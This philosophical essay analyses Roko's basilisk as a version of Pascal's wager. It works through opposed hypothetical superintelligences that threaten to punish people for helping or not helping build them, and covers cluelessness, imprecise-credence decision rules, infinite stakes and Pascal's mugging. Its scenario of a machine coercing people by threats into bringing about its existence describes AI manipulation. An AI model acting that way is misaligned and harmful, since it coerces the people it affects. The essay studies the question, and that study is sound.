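The answer depends on the relative strength of the evidence on each side. Suppose a person begins with equal credences in the two gods. They think that scripture multiplies the odds on the Christian-favouring god by between 1.5 and 4, and that the moral argument divides those odds by between 1.5 and 4. The final odds could then be from 0.375 to about 2.67 to one, so this person can't say which god is more likely. Another person might agree about the moral argument but think that scripture multiplies the odds by between 10 and 100. Their final odds are between 2.5 and about 67 to one, so the Christian-favouring god is more likely across the whole range, however unlikely both gods are.

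Duncan's conclusion therefore holds for people who share his low opinion of scripture, as he more or less admits when he asks those who disagree to accept that opinion for the sake of argument. It also depends on how strong the moral argument is. The sceptic-favouring god annihilates every theist, including those who examined the evidence carefully and honestly thought it sufficient. A god who cared about intellectual virtue would presumably save them as well, so the sceptic-favouring god does not reliably reward the quality that is supposed to make it more plausible.

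### Evidence about superintelligences

Duncan also considers gods who aren't morally perfect. Moral objections to such a god's policy aren't evidence against its existence, so the sceptic's god loses its advantage. But the Christian-favouring god loses the support of scripture, because Christian scripture doesn't describe a morally flawed god. Duncan sees no reason to think either imperfect god more likely than the other. A and B are in much the same position, since no scripture describes them and nobody supposes they have to be good. Any evidence that one is more likely would have to come from what we know about machines and the people who build them.

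The best argument that A is more likely than B is that A has an obvious motive. An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it exists, so machines with very different goals might all want people to help build them. B's threat seems to need a more specific explanation. And if A's threat works, people will help build A, which makes A more likely to exist.

The original table left out this last effect by assuming that one person's help doesn't change the probabilities. Suppose instead that helping A lowers the chance of B by a small amount e, since at most one of them will ever exist. Helping is then worth −c − (q − e)H and not helping is still worth −pH, so helping is better when:

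(p − q + e) × H > c

The increase in A's chance of existing doesn't appear in the formula because a helper is safe from A. If p and q are equal, H is a trillion and c is 100, helping is better when e exceeds one in ten billion. So the earlier conclusion that equal credences favour ordinary life holds only if the person has less influence than that. This calculation counts only the helper's own fate. Someone who cares about other people has a reason not to make A more likely, since A would punish everyone who hadn't helped.

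A second argument is that people won't pick their machines' goals at random from all possible goals. Machines from the same industry, and perhaps the same data, may well resemble one another. If most of them want to be built, there may be no equally likely group that wants the reverse. We can also make general predictions about a machine without knowing the details of its behaviour. A beginner can't foresee a strong chess program's moves but can expect it to value a queen above a pawn. A also has a larger audience to threaten, which may matter, because far more people have heard of Roko's basilisk than of any machine that would punish its helpers.

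One reply is that A's rivals want to exist too. A machine that could be built in A's place becomes less likely to be built whenever a person helps A, so it has a reason to discourage that help. On this view, B is an ordinary competitor, and there could be many others. But whether a competitor gives people a reason not to help A depends on how it would treat someone who helped nobody.

| Possible machine | Treatment of A's helpers | Treatment of people who help nobody | Effect on the choice |
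|---|---|---|---|
| A | Spares them | Punishes them | Favours helping A |
| A rival that punishes everyone who didn't help it | Punishes them | Punishes them equally | None |
| B | Punishes them | Spares them | Favours not helping |
| A machine that threatens nobody | Spares them | Spares them | None |

Suppose a person's credence is three in a million in A, two in a million in B, and twenty in a million in rivals that demand help for themselves. The rivals would punish this person whether or not they helped A, so they drop out of the comparison, and A is still ahead of B by one in a million. A large number of competitors therefore isn't enough to cancel A's threat. (The rivals do give the person a reason to help one of them instead.)

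The competitors matter more if they don't treat everyone equally. A rival might punish A's helpers more severely than people who did nothing, because it would see the helpers as having done more harm. That extra punishment counts against helping A, just as B's threat does. Other machines might punish anyone who gives in to threats, to discourage threats. How plausible this is depends on whether such machines would have a reason to carry out their threats.

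The argument from the common origin of machines also favors one side less than it seems to. People who build machines will try to give them human values, and if they partly succeed, many of the machines will care about human welfare and punish nobody. This lowers both p and q without showing which is lower. If the attempt fails, the machines may differ from one another as much as they differ from us, and there is no particular reason to expect them to threaten the same people. The basilisk's current fame probably has little influence on which machine eventually exists, though it might affect which threats are worth making.

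Another reply is that nobody knows which acts would help A. Someone who gives money to a laboratory might speed up A or one of its competitors, and a published warning might slow a project down or draw attention to it. Suppose an act has a chance g of counting as help for A, in the eyes of both A and B. The act is then worth −c − p(1 − g)H − qgH. Subtracting the value of doing nothing, which is −pH, leaves:

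g(p − q)H − c

Uncertainty about the act shrinks the advantage of helping but doesn't reverse it. If p is 0.000003, q is 0.000002, H is a trillion and c is 100, an act with a one in ten chance of counting as help is still better than doing nothing by 99,900.

The reply works better if it is about the agents themselves. For any particular act, such as giving money to a certain laboratory, there might be one machine that would punish people for doing it and another that would punish them for not doing it. The general point that machines want to exist doesn't help much in judging which machine is more likely, unless a person can tell which one the money would bring about. The same ignorance reduces e, because if the money is as likely to promote B as A, its expected effect on B's chance of existing is zero.

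There are some reasons to think A is more likely than B, and some reasons to doubt it. None of them comes from observing a superintelligence, and nobody has a method for turning them into precise probabilities.

### When equal credences are justified

People often respond to opposed agents by saying the possibilities cancel out. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines this kind of reasoning in ordinary decisions. She imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays both of them by a few seconds, and then other people they pass. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and even a tiny delay changes which child it is. Everything that child does, and everything that follows, is then partly a result of helping the old lady. These effects may easily matter more than the help itself, and nobody can foresee them.

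We should not expect the actual good and bad effects to cancel. Greaves compares them to a random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go up or down. The average distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it is about 8 units after 100 one-unit steps and about 80 after 10,000. The actual effects of A and B can't cancel either, because at most one of the two agents will exist.

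Effects can cancel in expectation even if they don't cancel in fact. Helping the old lady might lead to a good child being born where not helping would have led to a bad one. But the reverse might happen instead, and there's no reason to consider either more likely. If a person gives equal credence to both possibilities, these add nothing to the difference between the acts' expected values, and only the foreseeable effects are left. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if there is clear overall reason to think one act makes it more likely than the other does, even if it is extremely unlikely either way. So nobody can dismiss A's punishment just because it is improbable.

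The step to equal credences uses the principle of indifference, under which people should give equal credence to possibilities when they have no more evidence for one than for another. If you know nothing about a coin except that someone is about to toss it, a credence of one half in heads seems right, and 0.9 would be arbitrary.

Without restrictions, however, the principle contradicts itself. In Greaves's example, someone will take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each book has a cover of a single colour. The principle gives red a credence of one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are ten individual colours. James Lenman objected to indifference reasoning about unforeseeable effects, but Greaves argues that it is much less problematic than he and many others suppose. In simple cases, there is an obvious way to divide the possibilities because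 they come in pairs, each the reverse of the other.

The principle of indifference gives every possibility on a list the same probability, but it doesn't determine which list is correct. If the possibilities are "a machine that punishes people who don't help A" and "a machine that punishes people who do", they are equally likely. But the second could be split into rivals trying to take A's place and machines that punish anyone who gives in to a threat. If all three possibilities are equally likely, punishment for helping is twice as likely as punishment for not helping. Splitting the first possibility instead would reverse this result.

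Greaves calls the case of the old lady simple cluelessness. The evidence is perfectly symmetrical, because nothing suggests that helping her will lead to better children rather than worse ones. In complex cluelessness, there are some reasons to expect an act to have better effects than the alternative, others to expect worse effects, and no clear way to weigh them. Indifference doesn't apply there, since conflicting evidence isn't the same as no evidence. Greaves thinks this problem is real, and especially pressing for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can.

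Nothing suggests that an invented god who loves the number 7,412 is more likely than one who loves 7,413, so anyone who considers them at all should give them equal credence. The same goes for a machine that would punish everyone born on an even day of the month and one that would punish everyone born on an odd day. If we knew nothing about A and B except that their demands are opposite, equal credences would be justified for them too. If helping also had no noticeable effect on which agent came to exist, its ordinary downsides would then decide the matter.

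But Duncan's two gods, as he describes them, are a complex case, with scripture on one side and morality on the other. A and B are also a complex case. A's motive for wanting help and its relatively simple description count in its favour, while its competitors' motives and our ignorance of what would bring A about count against it. Anyone who says that the probabilities cancel is claiming to know that these considerations balance exactly, which is as hard to defend as claiming that A is more likely than B by one in a million.

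A little new evidence for one of two equally likely agents breaks the tie, but it will usually leave a person who can't weigh the evidence they already have as unsure as before. For example, a short paper arguing that machines tend to preserve themselves might make A seem slightly more likely, but someone whose estimate of the odds of A against B already ranges from a half to two still wouldn't know which is more likely.

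*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. One reason to doubt the distinction is that people who think hard enough about an apparently simple case can usually find slight evidence on each side. For example, stopping for the old lady might make a person late, and lateness might tend to have bad effects. If perfect symmetry is that rare in everyday life, it is unlikely to hold between two superintelligences about which people can already give conflicting arguments.

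## What should one do when the credences are vague or missing?

Someone who thinks the odds of A against B could be anything from a half to two has no single pair of credences to put into the threshold formula. Many philosophers think this state of mind is reasonable. Hájek and Jackson ask how probable it is that your neighbour has a can of tuna in the pantry. Hardly anyone would answer 0.6432, and many people couldn't say whether the probability is above one half. An imprecise credence represents such a state with the set of all probability functions that the person doesn't rule out, each of which gives every claim a precise probability. Their credence in a single claim is then usually a range, such as 0.3 to 0.8.

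The main reason for allowing ranges is that evidence can be too unspecific to support one number. Neiva, in *Pascal’s Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities*, contrasts a coin you know is fair with a coin of unknown bias. You have good evidence for a credence of one half that the fair coin will land heads, but almost no evidence for any particular credence about the other coin. Neiva follows the philosopher James Joyce in distinguishing incomplete evidence, which doesn't discriminate between the possibilities, from ambiguous evidence, which reasonable people can read in different ways. The evidence about A and B is both incomplete and ambiguous.

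Suppose that p and q could each be anything from one to two in a million, in any combination, while H is a trillion and c is 100. Helping is still worth −c − qH and not helping −pH, but both values now vary across the set of possible credences.

| | p = 0.000001, q = 0.000001 | p = 0.000002, q = 0.000001 | p = 0.000001, q = 0.000002 | p = 0.000002, q = 0.000002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help to build A | −1,000,100 | −1,000,100 | −2,000,100 | −2,000,100 |
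| Do not help | −1,000,000 | −2,000,000 | −1,000,000 | −2,000,000 |

### Rules for acting on a range

E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi defended, is among the most permissive well-known rules. It permits any act that has the highest expected utility on at least one probability function in the set. Here it permits both helping, which is better by 999,900 when p is two in a million and q is one in a million, and not helping, which is better in the other three columns.

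Maximality forbids an act only if some single alternative has a higher expected utility on every function in the set. Neither helping nor not helping beats the other on every function, so both are again permissible. The two rules always agree when there are only two acts, but they can disagree when there is a third. Suppose the person is sure that p and q add up to three in a million, and could buy protection from both agents for 1,800,000. Protection is better than helping when q is two in a million, and better than not helping when p is two in a million, so maximality permits it. But at every pair of credences, either helping or not helping is worth at least −1,500,050, so protection is never the best of the three acts and E-admissibility forbids it.

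Gamma-maximin gives a single answer in the original example. The person finds each act's lowest expected utility across the set and chooses the act for which it is highest. The minimum is −2,000,100 for helping and −2,000,000 for not helping, so they should not help.

Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, recommends treating a range as a second layer of uncertainty, about which expected utility is the right one. The person can then apply to expected utilities the rules that decision theorists use for outcomes of unknown probability. One of these rules yields gamma-maximin. Another is minimax regret, which minimises the largest amount by which the chosen act could fall short of the alternative. A third uses a weighted average of each act's highest and lowest expected utility, with weights that reflect the person's optimism.

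| Rule | Helping | Not helping | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | Best on some functions | Best on some functions | Either |
| Maximality | Not beaten on every function | Not beaten on every function | Either |
| Gamma-maximin (lowest expected utility) | −2,000,100 | −2,000,000 | Do not help |
| Maximax (highest expected utility) | −1,000,100 | −1,000,000 | Do not help |
| Minimax regret (largest shortfall) | 1,000,100 | 999,900 | Do not help |
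| Average of highest and lowest, equally weighted | −1,500,100 | −1,500,000 | Do not help |

The ordinary cost of helping decides the matter for the stricter rules only because p and q have exactly the same range. If the range for p went up to 2.001 in a million, the lowest expected utility of not helping would be −2,001,000, and gamma-maximin would require the person to help. Gamma-maximin favours helping whenever the top of p's range exceeds the top of q's by more than c/H, which is one in ten billion here. People who can't compare the credences that finely can hardly know the ends of the ranges any better. Lyon (2015) argues in *Vague Credence* that precise and imprecise probabilities represent two different aspects of credences that are often vague to some degree. On a view like this, it would be odd for a decision to depend on the tenth decimal place of an endpoint.

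E-admissibility and maximality don't have this problem, since small changes to the ends of the ranges leave both acts permissible. The complaint against them is that they permit too much. Duncan imagines a free choice between two lottery tickets. The first pays $3,000 and has a chance of winning between 0 and two thirds. The second pays $5,997 and has a chance between one third and 1. The first is therefore worth between $0 and $2,000 in expectation, and the second between $1,999 and $5,997. Duncan thinks the second is obviously the rational choice. He uses the example against a rule of Hájek's, under which neither ticket is better because the ranges overlap, but it also counts against E-admissibility and maximality. If the first ticket's chance is exactly two thirds and the second's is exactly one third, the first is worth a dollar more, and that one possibility is enough to make choosing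 it permissible.

Even so, these two rules can give a definite answer when the acts' ranges of expected utility overlap, because they compare the acts one credence function at a time. Suppose the person has no idea whether superintelligences of this kind are likely, but is confident that A is ten per cent more likely than B. If q runs from one to two in a million, p runs from 1.1 to 2.2 in a million. Helping then has the higher expected utility on every function, by between 99,900 and 199,900, so both rules require it. A looser rule, interval dominance, forbids an act only if its highest expected utility is below the lowest expected utility of an alternative. It would still permit not helping, because the two acts' ranges overlap. Neiva suggests that interval dominance may be too permissive to take seriously. The person therefore most needs an opinion about how p and q compare, which they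 could have without much idea of how large either is.

A connection between p and q can also be a reason to toss a coin. If the two credences always add up to three in a million, tossing a fair coin to decide whether to help has an expected utility of −1,500,050 on every credence function in the set. The worst expected utility is −2,000,100 for helping and −2,000,000 for not helping, so tossing the coin is now the best option under gamma-maximin. In the original example the coin does not work as a hedge, because both credences might be two in a million at once.

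### Ranges that reach zero

A range of credences raises no new problem for the canonical wager as long as every probability function in the set gives God a positive probability, since wagering then has infinite expected utility on all of them. Neiva confirms that if wagering and not wagering are the only acts, E-admissibility, maximality, gamma-maximin, maximax and interval dominance all require the person to wager. As with precise credences, though, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is as good as wagering outright. Schlesinger's rule of choosing the likeliest route to the infinite reward doesn't obviously help, because Neiva sees no principled way to decide which probability in the range to use.

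Hájek (2000), in *Objecting vaguely to Pascal's wager*, considered a person whose range of credences in God goes down to zero. Pascal's argument is meant to reach the same conclusion for everyone except strict atheists, whatever their probability functions. Hájek suggested that different people's probability functions could equally be different ways of making one person's vague opinion precise. If one of these functions gives God a probability of zero, only the values of a religious and a secular life without God matter on that function. If the secular life is better, wagering is best on some of the person's functions but not on all of them, so it isn't true that rationality requires the person to wager.

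Of the decision rules for vague credences that Neiva examines, only maximax still requires wagering for God without further information. E-admissibility and maximality permit not wagering if the secular life is at least as good as the religious one in a world without God. The verdict of gamma-maximin also depends on finite utilities, which Pascal did not need to specify.

Duncan replies that a person could use minimax regret, under which they should wager because not wagering risks an infinite shortfall. He also shows that if God's punishment for unbelief is finite, gamma-maximin lets a person decline to wager only if the highest credence in their range is no greater than the harm of false belief divided by the harm of the punishment. If the punishment is a thousand times as bad as a wasted religious life, that limit is one in a thousand. For A's threat, considered without B, the limit is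 c/H, or one in ten billion.

Duncan's other reply is that nobody should have a range that reaches zero. On the standard account of learning from evidence, called conditionalization, a probability of zero remains zero whatever a person later observes. So the bottom of the range could never rise, even if a booming voice came from the sky, a sea parted and many witnesses filmed it. Duncan, who isn't a believer, calls this dogmatism. A person with such a range would also refuse to spend a penny on a bet that pays $100 million if God exists.

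In *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability*, Rinard (2018) agrees that the wager fails for credence ranges that include zero, and gives three arguments that no rational person has such a range for a contingent claim, meaning one that could have been true or false. Neiva supports the conclusion but is wary of a general ban on zero. Under conditionalization, a person who learns something for certain gives its negation a probability of zero, so a ban at every stage of inquiry would conflict with learning from experience. Hájek and Jackson add that many philosophers of religion think God either exists necessarily or could not exist at all. An argument about contingent claims doesn't cover that view.

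Neiva leaves rival gods out of the decision table, and credences of zero have a different effect when agents make opposed threats. Suppose A threatens infinite punishment for not helping, and B threatens it for helping. If the credence ranges for A and B both exclude zero, helping and not helping are each worth −∞ on every credence function in the set, and the person may do either. If both ranges include zero, the set contains one function on which only B is possible, so helping is disastrous, and another on which only A is possible, so not helping is disastrous. The acts no longer tie on every function, but E-admissibility and maximality still permit both.

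With finite stakes, not helping is permissible under E-admissibility if some function in the set has p exceeding q by no more than c/H. So people who find Duncan's charge of dogmatism convincing can keep every credence about A and B above zero and still be free not to help.

### No probabilities at all

Pascal wrote that reason can decide nothing about God's existence, and Hájek and Jackson point out that this might justify having no credence in it at all, precise or imprecise. The expected utility of wagering is then undefined, because there is no probability by which to multiply the infinite reward.

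Having no credence is different from having a credence range from 0 to 1. Duncan observes that a person with that range could never narrow it by conditionalization, since the ends would stay at 0 and 1. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues that extreme imprecision makes inductive learning impossible in certain cases. Someone who is merely ignorant about A and B would presumably expect to learn something if a laboratory announced it was building one of them.

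If p and q are both missing, neither helping nor not helping has an expected utility. Hájek and Jackson note that missing probabilities don't affect Pascal's first argument, that a believer has nothing to lose. No similar argument applies to A and B, because helping is better than not helping if A exists and worse if B does.

The person can still compare outcomes directly. Under maximin, they choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of helping is −H − c and the worst outcome of not helping is −H, so they should not help. Under minimax regret, they look at how much worse each act turns out in each state than the best act for that state.

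| | Regret if A exists | Regret if B exists | Regret if neither exists | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help to build A | 0 | H + c | c | H + c |
| Do not help | H − c | 0 | 0 | H − c |

If A exists, for example, someone who didn't help suffers H but would have lost only c by helping, so their regret is H − c. With H at a trillion and c at 100, the largest regret is 1,000,000,000,100 for helping and 999,999,999,900 for not helping. Minimax regret also favours not helping, by 200. Maximin would favour helping if A's punishment exceeded B's by more than c, and minimax regret would favour it if the difference were more than 2c. Neither rule can separate the two acts if both punishments are infinite.

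Two hundred in a trillion is a weak basis for a decision, and both rules are suspect more generally because they ignore probabilities even when a person has them. If A were nearly certain to exist and B almost impossible, maximin and minimax regret would still favour not helping. Duncan describes a choice between one ticket that pays $100 if a red ball comes up and $200 otherwise, and another that pays $99 on red and $10,000 otherwise. Maximin selects the first ticket because its lowest payout is a dollar higher.

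The political philosopher John Rawls thought maximin was reasonable only when the probabilities are unknown or very insecure, the chosen act has a tolerable worst outcome, and the rejected acts have intolerable ones. Duncan repeats these conditions. Not helping fails the second condition, because its worst outcome is a punishment of a trillion. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield object instead that the worst thing a person can imagine might happen whatever they do. If some third machine might inflict the greatest possible suffering on everybody, so that losing c as well made no difference, maximin would permit both acts. Minimax regret would be unaffected, since a punishment that comes either way is no reason to regret the choice.

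Duncan accepts in a note that one could resist Pascal's wager by insisting that we are completely ignorant about how God would treat believers compared with non-believers. That also seems a natural position on A and B for anyone who can't weigh the arguments about machines at all. It leaves them without a reason to help, but it doesn't show that the two threats are equally serious.

### Does a small bonus settle the choice?

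Bales and colleagues imagine that your mother is in a valley about to flood and your father is on a hillside under an avalanche. You can save only one of them, and you have no preference between them. You then remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not of avalanche victims. Saving your father with counselling is better than saving him without it. If the two rescues had been exactly equal in value, the counselling would mean that you had to save your father, but most people would still have no preference.

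So the two rescues are incomparable rather than equal. If two options are equal in the strict sense used here, anything better than one is also better than the other. A small bonus to either would therefore settle the choice, and if it doesn't, the options weren't equal. In a less tragic example, MIT News describes someone torn between a career in journalism and a very different one, for whom an extra $50 a year in journalism wouldn't settle the choice.

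Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, calls this attitude insensitivity to mild sweetening. It is a problem for expected utility theory because utilities are numbers, and for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. No assignment of utilities can rank the better-paid journalism job above the ordinary one while making neither job better than, worse than or equal to the alternative career.

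Vague credences about A and B produce the same attitude, even though all the utilities are precise numbers. If p and q were equal and precise, not helping would be better by 100, and paying the person 200 to help would make helping better. When each credence is anything from one to two in a million, E-admissibility permits both acts with or without the payment. The payment would have to exceed 1,000,100 for helping to be better on every credence function. Without a payment, the cost of helping would have to rise from 100 to more than 1,000,000 before the person had to refuse. These amounts grow in proportion to H. With a stake of 10²⁰, the cost would need to exceed 10¹⁴.

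Under E-admissibility and maximality, the ordinary burden of helping settles the choice for someone who has good reason to think A and B equally likely, but not for someone who can't compare their likelihoods. Hare's article gives an argument that a small benefit should sometimes settle a choice between incomparable options too.

### Two opaque boxes

Hare supposes that he has no preference between two items, X and Y, and that adding a dollar to either wouldn't change this. Without letting him see, someone tosses a coin to decide which item goes in the left-hand box and which in the right-hand box, then adds a dollar to the right-hand box. Must he take the right-hand box?

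Bales and colleagues quote his arguments on both sides. One argument for taking the right box is that he knows of a reason to take it, the dollar, and of no reason to take the left. Another is that, apart from the dollar, the two boxes offer the same chances of the same items. Someone offered a single box containing X or Y, with or without a dollar, would be foolish to leave the dollar. If only the chances of the various outcomes matter, then someone choosing between the two boxes should also take the one with the dollar.

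The argument on the other side is that he knows what he would think if he could look inside. He would see either X and a dollar in one box and Y in the other, or Y and a dollar in one box and X in the other. In both cases he would have no preference and could take either box. Since he knows in advance that full information would leave him free to take either, it seems he must already be free to do so.

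Hare leans towards prospectism, which requires him to take the dollar. Under this theory, an act is permissible if it has the highest expected utility on at least one way of filling the gaps in a person's preferences so that every outcome gets a number. However Hare ranks X and Y, the right box has a higher expected utility than the left, by half the value the dollar adds to X plus half the value it adds to Y. Prospectism has the same form as E-admissibility, but uses a set of utility functions instead of a set of probability functions.

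Bales and colleagues reject prospectism. They hold that an act is permissible if its outcome is not worse than the alternatives' outcomes in any state of the world. They call this condition competitiveness, and both boxes meet it. They reply to Hare's point about considerations that the dollar isn't a separate reason, because the chooser can get it only by giving up whatever is in the left box. They also point out that prospectism's verdict depends on perfectly balanced credences. If a die roll had put X in the right box with a one-in-six chance and Y otherwise, the boxes would no longer offer the same chances, and prospectism would permit taking the left box. Yet a person with a single box should take the dollar whatever the odds. The debate is hard to settle by finding a better theory, since *Hard Choices Made Harder* shows that no decision theory for such cases can satisfy all of a handful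 of independently plausible constraints.

For A and B, the requirement of balance matters more than who is right about the boxes. Suppose again that their punishments are incomparable, with A threatening the person and B the person's children. Helping risks B's punishment and not helping risks A's, so the acts don't offer the same chances of the same outcomes, even if p equals q. Some ways of filling the gaps in the ranking make A's punishment much worse, so that helping has the higher expected utility, while others make B's worse, so that it doesn't. Prospectism then permits both acts, so the argument for taking the dollar doesn't support refusing to help because of the cost.

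A case that does fit Hare's pattern would need something like his coin. Imagine a person who must give 100 to one laboratory or 200 to another. Each gift would anger one of two machines, which threaten equal punishments, and a hidden toss of a fair coin decided which gift angers which machine. The person's credences in the machines may be as vague as you like. On every function in the set, each gift carries the same chance of punishment, namely half the credence in one machine plus half the credence in the other. The smaller gift is better by 100 on all of them, and both E-admissibility and maximality require it. (Someone persuaded by the argument from full information could still object that, after learning how the coin fell, the person might be free to make either gift.)

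No coin toss decided what A and B want, and a person who can't weigh the arguments for each doesn't know that the arguments balance. The cost of helping may still decide the choice in a weaker sense. Every rule in the table permits not helping, so a person may refuse simply to save 100. Under the permissive rules, though, they can't call someone else irrational for helping.

This freedom can be expensive if a person uses it repeatedly. Bales and colleagues describe someone who has no preference between two goods, swaps one for the other, pays ten cents to improve it, and then swaps back to the first. Each step is permissible, but the person ends up with what they had at the start and ten cents less. Someone might likewise pay 100 to begin helping A, give up, and later pay another 100 to begin again. If A counts giving up as a refusal, ten such rounds cost 1,000 and leave the person as exposed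 to A as someone who never helped. The philosopher Adam Elga has raised a related objection to imprecise credences, that a person who has them may apparently decline each of two bets that together guarantee a profit. Bales and colleagues mention one possible remedy, making a plan and keeping to it, or at least taking past choices into account. A person who refused to help A in order to save 100 would then not reopen the question each time they felt less sure.

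## What if one agent threatens or promises more than the others?

Most of the calculations for A and B have given them the same stake. Now let A's punishment be H₁ and B's be H₂. Helping is worth −c − qH₂ and not helping is worth −pH₁, so helping is better when:

pH₁ − qH₂ > c

An agent can make up for low credence by threatening a larger punishment. In the table, the credence in A is two in a million, the credence in B is three in a million, c is 100, and A and B take turns raising their punishments.

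| A's punishment | B's punishment | Help to build A | Do not help | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | −3,000,100 | −2,000,000 | Do not help |
| 10 trillion | 1 trillion | −3,000,100 | −20,000,000 | Help |
| 10 trillion | 100 trillion | −300,000,100 | −20,000,000 | Do not help |
| ω | 100 trillion | −300,000,100 | −0.000002ω | Help |
| ω | ω² | −0.000003ω² − 100 | −0.000002ω | Do not help |

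Which agent is more likely determines the choice only in the first row. In the other rows the larger punishment determines it, and in the last row it would still do so if the credence in B were one in a trillion.

Anyone can raise the stakes in this way, because neither machine exists. Someone who wants people to help A can describe a crueller A, and an opponent can reply with a crueller B. Duncan discusses the same bidding war among religious sects. It has no natural end, even with infinite stakes. Hájek points out that ω² is to ω as ω is to 1, and that ω³ exceeds ω² in the same way.

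Vague credences give only limited protection. When the stakes are equal, a person whose odds of A against B range from a half to two may refuse to help under E-admissibility. But if A's punishment is ten times B's, pH₁ is between 5 and 20 times qH₂, so helping is better on every credence function in the set unless both amounts are tiny. Maximin, which uses no probabilities, is no safer because it also recommends giving in to the larger threat.

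### Infinities of different sizes

One endless punishment can be worse than another by a finite factor. Hájek compares drinking superb cognac forever with drinking mediocre coffee forever. If the cognac brings 2 units of utility per unit of time and the coffee 1, both totals are infinite, but the cognac's running total is always higher, and the long-run averages are 2 and 1. Similarly, if A's endless torment is twice as intense as B's, A's threat carries more weight whenever it is more than half as probable as B's. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) treats Pascal's wager in much the same way. If an eternity in heaven is worth kω, where k is an ordinary number, a chance p of it is worth pkω, so a better heaven can compensate for a lower probability.

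Chen and Rubio also consider infinities written as ω₀, ω₅, ω₁₀₀ and so on, each larger than any finite multiple of those with smaller subscripts. In a second version of their example with Zeus, Athena and Apollo, the gods offer different amounts.

| | Zeus exists | Athena exists | Apollo exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worship Zeus | ω₁₀₀ | ω₀ | −ω₅ | 100 |
| Worship Athena | −ω₁₀₀ | ω₀ | −ω₅ | 100 |
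| Worship Apollo | −ω₁₀₀ | ω₀ | −ω₅ | 100 |
| Be an atheist | −ω₁₀₀ | ω₀ | ω₁₃₇ | 100 |

Suppose the credences are 0.5 in Zeus, 0.3 in Athena, 0.1 in Apollo and 0.1 in no god. The two best options are worth:

- worshipping Zeus: 0.5ω₁₀₀ + 0.3ω₀ − 0.1ω₅ + 10
- being an atheist: −0.5ω₁₀₀ + 0.3ω₀ + 0.1ω₁₃₇ + 10

With the same credences and equal stakes, worshipping Zeus was best. Now atheism is best, because a tenth of ω₁₃₇ is more than any multiple of ω₁₀₀. This is true even though Apollo is only a fifth as likely as Zeus, and it would still be true if Apollo's probability were one in a trillion.

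Chen and Rubio's next variant reverses the result by making the credence in Apollo infinitesimal. At 1/ω₁₃₇, his reward adds only ω₁₃₇/ω₁₃₇, or 1, to the value of atheism, and worshipping Zeus is best again. (They print −1 here, a slip that doesn't affect the ranking.)

To explain what an infinitesimal credence could be, Chen and Rubio imagine Blaise, who has a ticket for salvation that he wouldn't sell at any price. He then receives so much evidence that the ticket is fake that he would sell it for some sum, but he still wouldn't give it away. If salvation is worth ω to him, his credence in the ticket must now be infinitesimal.

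It is hard to see how ordinary evidence could bring Blaise to this point. If each discovery divides the odds by a million, his credence remains an ordinary positive number, however many discoveries he makes. He would need evidence that was infinitely more likely if the ticket were fake than if it were real, or an infinitesimal credence to begin with.

An infinitesimal credence also protects a person only from stakes up to a certain size. Hájek notes that a credence of 1/√ω in a reward of ω still gives an infinite expected utility of √ω. Likewise, someone with a credence of 1/ω₁₃₇ in Apollo should go back to atheism if Apollo's reward rises to ω₁₃₈.

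### Pascal's mugging

A vast finite stake is enough to cause the same trouble. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who says our world is a computer simulation and demands five dollars. Unless he gets the money, he will use magic powers from outside the simulation to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

The arrows are a notation by the computer scientist Donald Knuth for numbers too large to write out. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. Each further arrow repeats the previous operation:

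- 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it

The stranger's number has one more arrow than that.

Yudkowsky was worried about how a machine would assign probabilities. In Solomonoff induction, one formal version of Occam's razor, the probability of a hypothesis before any evidence halves with each binary digit added to the shortest computer program that describes it. But a short program can produce an enormous number. If adding an arrow to the threat lengthens the program by ten digits, for example, the probability falls by a factor of 1,024, while the number of victims might rise from 3↑↑3 to 3↑↑↑3. The stake grows much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky imagines a probability with as many zeros after the decimal point as the Bible has letters, and multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by it makes practically no difference.

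Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, which Hájek and Jackson retell, has a promise and smaller numbers. A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal, and offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal's credence that the mugger will deliver is one in 10 quadrillion. The offer's expected value is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

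Hájek and Jackson add that the mugger hardly needs to speak. There is some probability that any stranger in a stadium would repay the gift of a wallet with a vast reward, so the same calculation could imply that people should keep giving their wallets away. But a stranger might also respond by inflicting many days of misery. Hájek and Jackson find it hard to see what the sum would be with all these possibilities included.

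### Why opposed muggers might not cancel

Yudkowsky thinks the multiplicity of gods easily answers the original wager. There is "an Allah for every Christ", and a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. All these gods offer infinity, and he describes infinities as featureless and all the same size, so it is easy to argue that they cancel. (Strictly, the expected utilities tie or are undefined.)

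In the finite version, the two outcomes cancel only if they are exactly equally likely. If paying the mugger is even slightly more likely to save 3↑↑↑↑3 people than to kill them, the difference in probability multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 is larger than anything else in the calculation. Yudkowsky expects a human to laugh and keep the five dollars, but a machine built to calculate expected utilities would act on the difference.

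Hájek and Jackson report Hiller and Hansen's reply that for each mugger there is a symmetric one who offers a similar reward for refusing. This is the many-gods objection again, and it is consistent with ordinary expected utility theory. But it works only if the two muggers are almost perfectly matched, because the threshold c/H is practically zero when H is 3↑↑↑↑3.

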